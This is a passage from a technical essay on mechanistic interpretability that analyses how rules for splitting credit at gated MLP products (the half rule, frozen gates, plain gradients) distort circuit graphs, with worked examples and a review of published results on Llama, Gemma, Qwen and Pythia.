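| Shapley or integrated gradients, whole graph | all six | 8 |
| Zero ablation | all six | 8 |

The half rule, which is supposed to keep gate sources in the graph, leaves the same edges as freezing the gates. The edge from N1 to N2 carries 3 units and passes the threshold, but the two edges into N1 carry 1.5 each and don't. N1 then has no inputs, so it is removed too.

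Suppose A detects a request, B detects that the text concerns weapons, C carries a tendency to refuse, and the output is the score for refusing. The full graph shows a model that refuses when all three are present. With the half rule or frozen gates, only C and D remain, and the model appears to refuse whatever the prompt contains. Freezing the up branches leaves A and D, and the model appears to refuse any request. Both of these reduced graphs omit weapons, so a safety researcher who relied on either would look for the wrong fix.

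D's rank is also misleading. Under the half rule, D outranks A and B, although removing A or B lowers the output by 6 and removing D lowers it by only 2. D also outranks A and B with frozen gates, and it outranks B and C with frozen up branches. Under the whole-graph Shapley value, all four sources tie. The tie is a valid division of the output, but the Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of removals, so someone using it to decide what to ablate first would have no reason to choose A over D.

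The pruned graphs score poorly on a faithfulness test. Keeping only C and D gives an output of 2, for a faithfulness of 0.25, the same as keeping D alone. But they get a perfect score on the test for circuit completeness, because removing either C and D or A and D takes the output to 0. When sources multiply, removing any one of them is enough to break the behaviour, so an incomplete circuit can pass this test easily.

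The threshold matters as much as the rule. At 1.4 the half rule would keep the whole graph, and at 2.5 it would lose D. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned attribution graphs from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B under nine combinations of thresholds. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 33% of the edges that appeared in either one for Gemma, and 35% for Llama. The circuits differed this much even though the graphs use transcoder features and so have no gate products to divide.

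### A small change in one source

Two prompts differ only in A, which is 1.9 on the first and 2 on the second. N1 and the output each rise by 0.3, from 5.7 to 6 and from 7.7 to 8.

Plain gradients multiply A's change of 0.1 by a gradient of 3 and get 0.3, which is exact. The half rule's coefficient is a quarter of that gradient, so it gives 0.075. Freezing the gates gives 0. Freezing the up branches gives 0.3, but the 0.3 is correct only because A acts through the gate at every neuron on its path. If B had changed instead, freezing either kind of branch would have given 0, because B enters N1 through the up branch but reaches N2 through the gate. Integrated gradients between the two prompts and the midpoint identity applied at each neuron both give A the full 0.3.

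When all four sources rise to their current values from 5% below them, the output rises by 0.956. The estimated rise is 1.0 with plain gradients and 0.4 with the half rule. The direct path supplies about a tenth of the actual rise but makes up a quarter of the half rule's estimate.

### Compounding over many layers

How fast the errors grow depends on what feeds the gates. If each gated neuron multiplies the previous one by a new source, as N2 does with C, plain gradients from a zero reference give attributions that sum to $k+1$ times the output after $k$ neurons. If the previous neuron feeds both branches, each layer squares its input, and the multiple doubles with each layer. The half rule conserves the total in both cases, but it gives only $1/2^k$ of the true effect of a small change in the first source.

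| Gated neurons in the chain | Plain gradients from zero, fresh source at each: total ÷ output | Plain gradients from zero, both branches fed by the chain: total ÷ output | Half rule, small change in the first source: estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

A direct path such as D's keeps its correct value in every row, so the errors distort the comparison between deep and direct paths that a circuit graph is supposed to show.

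These are worst cases, because in a transformer most of the signal can pass a layer through the residual stream without entering a gate. For a milder estimate, suppose the stream is a single number, and each layer multiplies it by itself, scales the product by a constant so that it equals a tenth of the stream's current value, and adds the result to the stream. A small change then grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, while the half rule uses 1.1. After 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, the half rule gives 6% of the true change, and plain gradients from a zero reference give 16 times the output. Both errors are large, but far smaller than a factor of $2^{32}$, about four billion.

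Designers of attribution methods know about this growth. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes a vector backward from the output through both branches of each gated neuron, and requires the two branches' weights to sum to 1, partly to stop the vector's size from exploding. Shrinkage gets less attention, perhaps because a missing edge is harder to notice than a very large one.

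This repeated halving could matter at thresholds people use. In a case study of how Llama answers questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose credit was at least 0.5% of the metric, whatever its layer. They used a zero reference, so the half rule conserved credit. In a chain of eight gated neurons with a new source at each, the first source would get 1/256 of the chain's credit, or 0.39%. That source would be dropped even if the chain carried the entire metric and removing the source would reduce the metric to zero. Whether real circuits contain such chains would need to be tested, and residual connections make pure ones unlikely.

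*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint of the expected pattern in models that grade text. Feldhus and colleagues traced the same circuits twice from paired prompts, once with plain gradients and once with RelP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. In Gemma-3-12B, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, both versions concentrated on the middle and late layers, but plain gradients also found some activity in layers 3 to 15 that RelP's rules suppressed. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that RelP's rules may be numerically more stable through normalisation. Halving at every gate would also weaken early layers most, because their credit passes through the most gates. Since the rules changed together, the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

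### Which comparisons remain reliable

The choice of rule doesn't change the relative scores of sources that feed only the same branch of a bilinear neuron, as long as the rule gives that branch some credit. If A were two attention heads adding 1.5 and 0.5 to the gate reading, the first would get three times as much credit as the second under plain gradients, the half rule and the Shapley value.

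Comparisons between the gate and up sources of one neuron are reliable if both branches moved by the same fraction between the prompts, because the half rule then shrinks both credits equally. They can fail when the branches move in opposite directions. For example, if A falls from 3 to 2 while B rises from 1.8 to 3, N1 rises from 5.4 to 6.

| Rule | A | B | Total (true change +0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
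| Plain gradients | −3.0 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Half rule | −1.5 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Midpoint identity | −2.4 | +3.0 | +0.6 |

Plain gradients and the half rule both attribute more influence to A than to B and imply that N1 fell, when it actually rose. The exact division attributes more influence to B.

Ranking components within a layer is usually safer than ranking them across layers, because contributions from the same depth tend to pass through the same number of gates. But A and D could be attention heads in the same layer, one acting through N1 and N2 and the other writing directly to the output. Their credits would then be on scales that differ by a factor of four.

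Edge credits are least reliable when a single threshold is applied across depths. Under the half rule, the threshold removes deep interactions first, while under plain gradients from a zero reference it favours them. Taking the top $k$ edges has the same problem, since it applies one cut-off to credits that have shrunk or grown by different amounts. One could keep a quota of edges per layer, but this assumes that every layer is equally important.

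### Checks on a real graph

Adding up the credits is the check that needs the least compute, and it is more informative at several depths than at the input alone. In the worked example, plain gradients give a total of 8 at N2 and D, 14 at N1, C and D, and 20 at the four sources. The total jumps at each product, which shows where the double counting occurs. For paired prompts, the credits should add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts, and a half-rule total far below that is a sign of shrinkage.

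Small losses of credit in each layer also add up. Jantsch and colleagues measured a normalised gap of 0.73 between the credits at the input and the score they should explain, where 0 would be exact, compared with 1.01 for gradient-times-input. They attribute their method's gap to its approximation of the attention softmax, which loses about 2.3% of the credit in each layer.

More than one rule can give a correct sum, so the next step is to trace the graph with a second rule and see which edges change. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit with several kinds of discovery method for this purpose. The comparison needs a baseline, since graphs also change when the data change. For Qwen2.5-7B on the sentence task, Feldhus and colleagues found that the top 200 edges from plain gradients and from RelP's rules had an overlap of 0.37. Graphs from two halves of the data, both traced with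 plain gradients, had an overlap of 0.65 to 0.70, so switching the rules changed the graph considerably more than resampling the prompts did.

Parekh keeps only the edges that appear under every pruning threshold, and warns that the settings must not be nested. If each one keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the strictest graph. Keeping only the edges on which different attribution rules agree can also remove important sources. The pruned graphs in the worked example share only N2→output and D→output, and N2 then has no inputs, so the consensus circuit is D alone, the source whose removal matters least. Pooling ranks doesn't necessarily help either. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) combines the rankings of two attribution methods with different mechanisms to reduce false negatives, but adding the ranks from the two freezing rules here puts D first, ahead of A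 and C, with B last. Both approaches favour the sources on which the rules agree, which are the ones that avoid the gates.

Disagreement between the rules is therefore more useful as a list of edges to patch. Two lists of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.42 share about 118 edges, and about 164 edges appear in only one list. Patching those 164 takes 164 extra runs per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues had up to half a million candidate edges per example. In the worked example, the rules assign A contributions from 0 to 6, and setting A to zero resolves the disagreement because the output falls from 8 to 2.

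Patching two sources together can also reveal a product. Removing either A or B alone lowers the output by 6, but removing both also lowers it by 6 rather than 12, so they contribute to the same 6 units. Removing A and D together lowers the output by 8, the sum of their separate effects, so their contributions add.

Dividing each patched component's credit by its measured effect and comparing the ratios across depths can reveal shrinkage. For the half rule, the ratios are ¼ for A and B, ½ for C and 1 for D, which show how many gates are on each route. A correlation coefficient alone doesn't always reveal shrinkage. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues score attribution methods by their Pearson correlation with activation patching, which doesn't change if every credit is too small by the same factor.

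Finally, some patches should test edges that every rule has discarded. Plain gradients and the half rule both gave almost no credit to R, the source that held a gate shut, so comparing them would never have put R on the disputed list. Patching a random sample of discarded edges gives a rough estimate of how often the rules miss such a source. Sources that jointly hold a gate shut have to be patched as a group.

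## What experiments on language models show

Based on the worked example, the split at each product should change a circuit graph. Testing this in a real model requires varying only the split, which few researchers have done. The closest published test is by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues in *Dual Path Attribution*, a method they presented at ICML 2026 and later renamed Layer-wise Target Propagation.

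### Varying only the split

The method starts from the output direction $t$ of the word to be explained and passes it back through the network layer by layer. At a gated neuron it sends back a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each branch:

$$(1-p)\,\frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(a)}{a}\,b\,\lambda\,w_{\text{gate}} \;+\; p\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,\lambda\,w_{\text{up}}, \qquad \lambda = w_{\text{down}}\cdot t.$$

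Here $p$ is the up branch's share, and λ measures how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes the word. This version of the formula follows the derivation in Jantsch and colleagues' appendix. The version in their main text omits the factor $b$, so implementing it as printed would give source P a third of its proper credit, and the wrong sign whenever the up reading is negative.

A source that adds $a_i$ to the gate reading and $b_i$ to the up reading then gets

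$$\mathrm{credit}_i = \lambda\,h\left[(1-p)\,\frac{a_i}{a} + p\,\frac{b_i}{b}\right],$$

which is the fixed-share formula multiplied by λ. A sweep over $p$ therefore compares rules that a conservation check can't tell apart.

Jantsch and colleagues ran the sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with attention credit fixed at half for values and a quarter each for queries and keys. One test used indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". They ranked all attention heads and MLP neurons by credit. For the disruption curve, they set the top-ranked components to zero and recorded how far the probability of the correct word fell. For the recovery curve, they set everything except the top-ranked components to zero and recorded how much of the probability remained. The total score, which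 they call total AUC, is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve. It is unrelated to the AUC in the study of truth directions.

The other test ranked input tokens in film reviews from the IMDb dataset and set token embeddings to zero in the same way. A higher total is better in both tests, and a dash marks an untested value.

| Share p to the up branch | Components, IOI | Input tokens, IMDb |
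|---|---|---|
| 0 (up branch frozen) | 144.4 | 32.4 |
| 0.1 | 153.4 | – |
| 0.2 | 148.6 | 38.1 |
| 0.3 | 132.5 | – |
| 0.4 | – | 38.9 |
| 0.5 (half rule) | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| 0.6 | – | 36.9 |
| 0.7 | 56.8 | – |
| 0.9 | – | 29.6 |
| 1 (gate frozen) | 45.0 | 26.2 |

How credit is split between the gate and the up branch strongly affects component attribution. Giving all the credit to the gate scored more than three times as high as giving it all to the up branch, and splitting it equally scored 43% below the best setting. For token attribution, every setting from 0.2 to 0.6 scored within two points of the best.

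Freezing the gate did worst in both columns. This agrees with the Mamba comparison, where halving beat freezing the SiLU gate, but is the opposite of the LSTM results.

How the method compares with others also depends on $p$. In the main IOI comparison, which used equal shares, it scored 86.9, while simply ranking attention heads by activation size scored 92.9. With 10% to the up branch, the method would have scored well above this baseline, but choosing $p$ from the same results one reports would be unfair to the baseline.

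Jantsch and colleagues nevertheless recommend equal shares as a default, mainly because they conserve credit. Every value of $p$ conserves credit at the product, however, so conservation does not favour one half. They also prefer a balanced split when nothing is known about the task, but for scoring components their own sweep gives a reason to depart from it. They suggest adapting the weights to the task as future work.

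### Why the best split differs

The two columns differ in both the task and the unit being scored, so comparing them can't show which difference moved the optimum. Further sweeps scored both tokens and components on the same dataset of factual prompts, Known 1000. Token scores again peaked in the middle, when 50% to 70% of the credit went to the up branch and other content pathways. Component scores peaked when that share was around 20%. The unit therefore seems to matter more than the task.

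Jantsch and colleagues explain this by distinguishing content from control. In their view, a token's importance depends mostly on the content it supplies, while an individual component's role depends more on control, meaning gates, queries and keys. Their attention results on IOI don't fit this very well. When they varied the attention weights and left the MLP split at one half, the best setting scored 87.7 and gave half the credit to values and half to queries and keys together. Giving all the credit to queries and keys scored 54.1, and giving it all to values scored 29.1. If components mattered mainly through control, the best setting should have given more credit to queries and keys than to values.

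Depth is another possible explanation. If a component acts through a chain of four gated neurons and enters each one by the gate, equal shares leave it with 1/16 of the chain's credit, or 6%, while $p = 0.1$ leaves it with $0.9^4$, or 66%. When components from early and late layers are ranked together, this shrinkage can push important early ones far down the list. Token embeddings all enter at the bottom of the network, so the shrinkage affects them more evenly. Each embedding also feeds both branches of many neurons, which makes the choice of $p$ less important.

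This would explain why the token curve is flatter, but it would explain the preference for the gate only if the important components in IOI act mostly through gates. A component that entered the same four neurons through the up branch would keep 0.01% at $p = 0.1$. If depth is the reason, the advantage of a low $p$ should shrink when one ranks components within a single layer, and this would be easy to check.

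### What the zero-ablation score rewards

A score above 100 means that, averaged over the circuit sizes, the partial model gave the correct word a higher probability than the intact model did. This can happen because some components lower that probability. In IOI, certain attention heads suppress the correct name, and a ranking that puts such components last scores higher because smaller circuits exclude them. Even with equal shares, keeping about 0.001% of the components raised the probability above 140% of its normal value, and it fell again as components that lower it were added back.

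A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 has overshot the ideal of 1, but the excess still raises the total AUC. Disruption was close to zero for almost every method on IOI, so nearly all the differences come from recovery. A low $p$ may have scored 153 partly because it is good at finding suppressors, which is useful but isn't the same as reproducing the behaviour. A different split might score best on a measure that penalised overshooting.

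The choice of zero as the replacement value also matters. Suppose P contributes 1.5 to the gate reading on average, and Q contributes 0 to the up reading on average. Setting either source to zero lowers the neuron's activation by 5.28. Setting P to its average lowers the activation by only 1.61, while setting Q to its average still lowers it by 5.28. Rules that give more credit to the up branch would therefore score better on a test that uses average values. For a neuron with the opposite averages, rules that give more credit to the gate would score better, so the best $p$ under mean ablation is an open question.

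Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing components can put the network into states it never normally enters, so they compared their credits with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 IOI prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. This is good evidence that the method finds important heads when it uses equal shares. They didn't repeat the comparison for neurons or for other values of $p$. Repeating it at $p = 0.1$ would show whether the large gain in AUC comes with better estimates of causal effects.

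Small differences in the sweep also deserve little weight, because the results come from single runs. The equal-share setting scored 30.2 on IMDb in the main comparison but 38.3 in the sweep, and that 8.1-point difference is far larger than the 0.6 gap between 40% and 50%. The gap between 153 and 88 on IOI is much less likely to be noise.

### RelP against attribution patching

RelP has more published results than any other method that uses the half rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP and ordinary attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles, and compared both methods' scores with exact activation patching. Their headline result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. GPT-2 has no gated layers, so the half rule did not contribute to that improvement.

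The table gives the correlations for the three gated models and two ungated ones. In each pair, attribution patching comes first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B (gated) | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B (gated) | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B (gated) | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
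| GPT-2 Large (ungated) | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M (ungated) | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in every row, but it is less clear how much the half rule contributed. For MLP outputs, the average gain was 0.62 across the study's five ungated models and 0.15 across its three gated ones. For the residual stream, the average gain was smaller for the ungated models (0.18) than for the gated ones (0.31). These averages mix models of different sizes and families, and attribution patching was already so accurate on Gemma's MLP outputs that there was little room for improvement. The results for ungated models do show that RelP's other rules can produce very large improvements without halving.

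RelP may be less accurate on larger models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study, its correlation with patching effects for MLP outputs was 0.622, which accounts for only about 39% of the variance in those effects. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, the correlation was 0.981. Even the high correlations don't rule out the half rule's undercount, because correlation ignores the overall scale of the attributions.

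Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze the attention pattern in any model in these experiments, although doing so is one of RelP's standard rules. On GPT-2 and Pythia, they applied rules only to normalisation and the activation function. On the gated models, they also applied one to the product. They don't report a run on the gated models without the half rule, which would have isolated its effect.

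The comparison between gated and ungated models gives a different result for Layer-wise Target Propagation. Jantsch and colleagues tested it against attribution patching on five gated models, with two component-scoring tasks each, and it had the higher total in all ten comparisons. On GPT-2 Large, which is ungated, attribution patching had the higher total on both tasks, by 230.7 to 191.1 on factual prompts and by 142.0 to 112.3 on IOI. This is what we would expect if handling the gate well were a large part of the method's advantage. But GPT-2 Large is the only ungated model in the comparison, and it is much older than the others and differs from them in many ways besides its MLP layers.

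### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Correlations for whole layers are weak evidence about the individual gated neurons that a detailed circuit graph contains. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) applied RelP to single neurons. Their subject-verb agreement test has four sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activations.

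With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. Integrated gradients did worse at the same circuit size, despite needing ten times as many backward passes. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues replaced the paired sentences with a zero reference.

These circuits are surprisingly good for a rule that should undercount changes between similar sentences. One likely reason is that the most important neurons are in late layers. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list the neurons that integrated gradients scored highest. The top five are all at the last token, in the final three of the model's 32 layers, with scores from 0.25 to 0.52. The listed neurons at the subject are in layers 12 to 25, and none scores above 0.16. Credit for a neuron in the last few layers passes through few or no later products,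 so halving barely affects it. Agreement is therefore a milder test of how to split a product than a behaviour that depends on long chains of early neurons would be.

RelP may have beaten integrated gradients for two reasons. First, with enough steps, the variant of integrated gradients in this test reproduces activation patching of single neurons, but the circuit test measures how well a set of neurons works together while hundreds of thousands of others stay at their averages. Good estimates of individual effects needn't produce the best set. Second, ten steps may have been too few, and Arora and colleagues mention numerical error as a weakness of integrated gradients.

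Edges should be more sensitive to the split, since each edge ends at a product. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues used RelP with gradients blocked through the MLP layers between each edge's two neurons, and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. This beat both integrated gradients and RelP without the blocking. But the result barely tests halving. With those layers blocked, every path from one neuron to another crosses exactly one product, the one inside the target neuron. Halving therefore multiplies all these edges by the same ½, and can change their ranking only through the target neurons' own scores. An unequal split between gate and up would change the ranking directly, but Arora and colleagues didn't try one.

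In one case study, RelP selected 257 neurons when the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the descriptions. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. High-scoring neurons can evidently have strong, understandable effects. But intervening on selected neurons can't reveal neurons that the selection missed, and the half rule is expected to miss those whose credit has shrunk.

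### A tie on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a shared test for methods that find circuits. Its circuits connect whole MLP layers and attention heads instead of neurons. One of its measures is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. Lower is better, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. Components outside the circuit take their activations from a counterfactual prompt. Arora and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3.1. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and ARC consists of school science questions at two levels of difficulty.

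| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching, plain gradients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients (IG-inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

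RelP ties with uncorrected gradients in the benchmark table, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best-performing attribution method. It is the sole leader only on the harder science questions, and both versions of edge attribution patching beat it on the easier ones. Arora and colleagues also tried several variants of RelP and report the best, which slightly favors it in the comparison.

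The tie is less puzzling because, for small changes between paired prompts, plain gradients are nearly exact at a product, while the half rule gives only about half of the true change. RelP's treatment of normalisation and activation functions might have helped by about as much as the halving hurt. It is just as possible that none of RelP's modifications matters much for components this large. Two of the five tasks also left almost no room to improve, since several methods scored 0.01 or less.

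### Has anyone isolated the half rule?

Arora and colleagues change four operations at once: normalisation, attention, SiLU and the product. None of their experiments removes only the halving at the product. The comparison by Feldhus and colleagues, in which RelP's rules suppressed early-layer activity in Gemma, has the same problem. The sweep by Jantsch and colleagues does isolate the split, but their two weights always sum to 1, so it compares only rules that conserve credit. It doesn't test whether conserving credit is better than counting the product twice.

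Edin and colleagues come closer to an ablation. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), halves gradients at every product in the transformer, freezes the divisor in normalisation, and flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that gradients don't vanish when an attention head reads similar information from several positions. They report that GIM performed best of the methods they compared on MIB's circuit track. They also tested the halving separately, and found that combining it with freezing the divisor gave considerably larger gains than either did alone.

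This finding is useful, but two of the three halved products are in attention (queries times keys, and attention weights times values), so a gain from halving all three could come entirely from attention.

There is a mathematical reason to expect halving and freezing to work better together, at least with a zero reference. The earlier calculations of doubling all treated the normalisation divisor as a constant, but plain gradients let it vary. If every source grows by 1%, the divisor does too, so the normalised input and every neuron's activation stay the same. The layer therefore has degree 0 in its unnormalised input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. By Euler's theorem, its gradient-times-input credits then sum to zero, and halving them leaves the sum at zero.

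For example, suppose the residual stream has only two entries, 2 from P and 3 from Q, and a bilinear neuron multiplies them after normalisation. The root-mean-square of the entries is √6.5, so the activation is 6/6.5 ≈ 0.92.

| Treatment | P | Q | Total (activation 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | +0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Halving only | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Frozen divisor only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
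| Both | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The two changes conserve credit exactly only when used together, so testing the half rule by adding it to otherwise plain gradients would be misleading. A fairer test would remove it from the full set of rules.

### Later uses of RelP

Researchers have continued to use both corrected and uncorrected gradients in 2026. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora and colleagues, builds neuron graphs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 32B, again using RelP and blocking gradients through intermediate MLP layers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons with plain attribution patching and justifies the choice by citing that method's strong results on MIB. Those results are for whole MLP layers and attention heads, so they offer limited support for scoring neurons.

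*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also applies the half rule to gated layers, using RelP, but takes the gradient from the counterfactual prompt instead of the original one. This can make the undercount worse. In the earlier example where the product rises by 5, the half rule gives 3 with the gradient from the original prompt and 2 with the gradient from the counterfactual prompt.

The most detailed check of RelP on neurons comes from a model without gates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia models during training. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their 50 highest-scoring neurons, and both methods ranked all 18 neurons in the top 35. Using a zero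 reference instead of a paired one did not change the order of the top 50.

Pythia has no gate product to divide, so the half rule plays no part in it, and 44 out of 50 indicates roughly how well the two methods agree without one. If the same check on a similar gated model gave a much lower figure, that would suggest that the product caused the drop, and the two references might no longer be interchangeable either.

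Yao and colleagues also tested blocking gradients through all later MLP layers, so that credit reached a neuron only through the residual stream and attention. In a gated model, this would avoid the split, because no later product would affect a neuron's score. Blocking kept 42 of the top 50 neurons found without it, but only 356 of the top 1,024. They warn that it underrates neurons that work through later MLP layers. Blocking therefore seems safe for finding a behaviour's strongest neurons, at least for agreement in Pythia, but it discards much of the information needed for a complete graph.

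Testing the half rule on its own would take little new software, because Jantsch and colleagues have published their code and their method already has separate weights for the gate and up branches. Setting both weights to 1 would count each product twice, as plain gradients do, while leaving the treatment of normalisation, attention and SiLU unchanged. One could then compare the results from this setting, equal shares and the 10% split with exact patching of individual neurons. The comparison should cover both similar and very different prompts and report each layer separately, because the expected errors depend on the layer and on how much the prompts differ.
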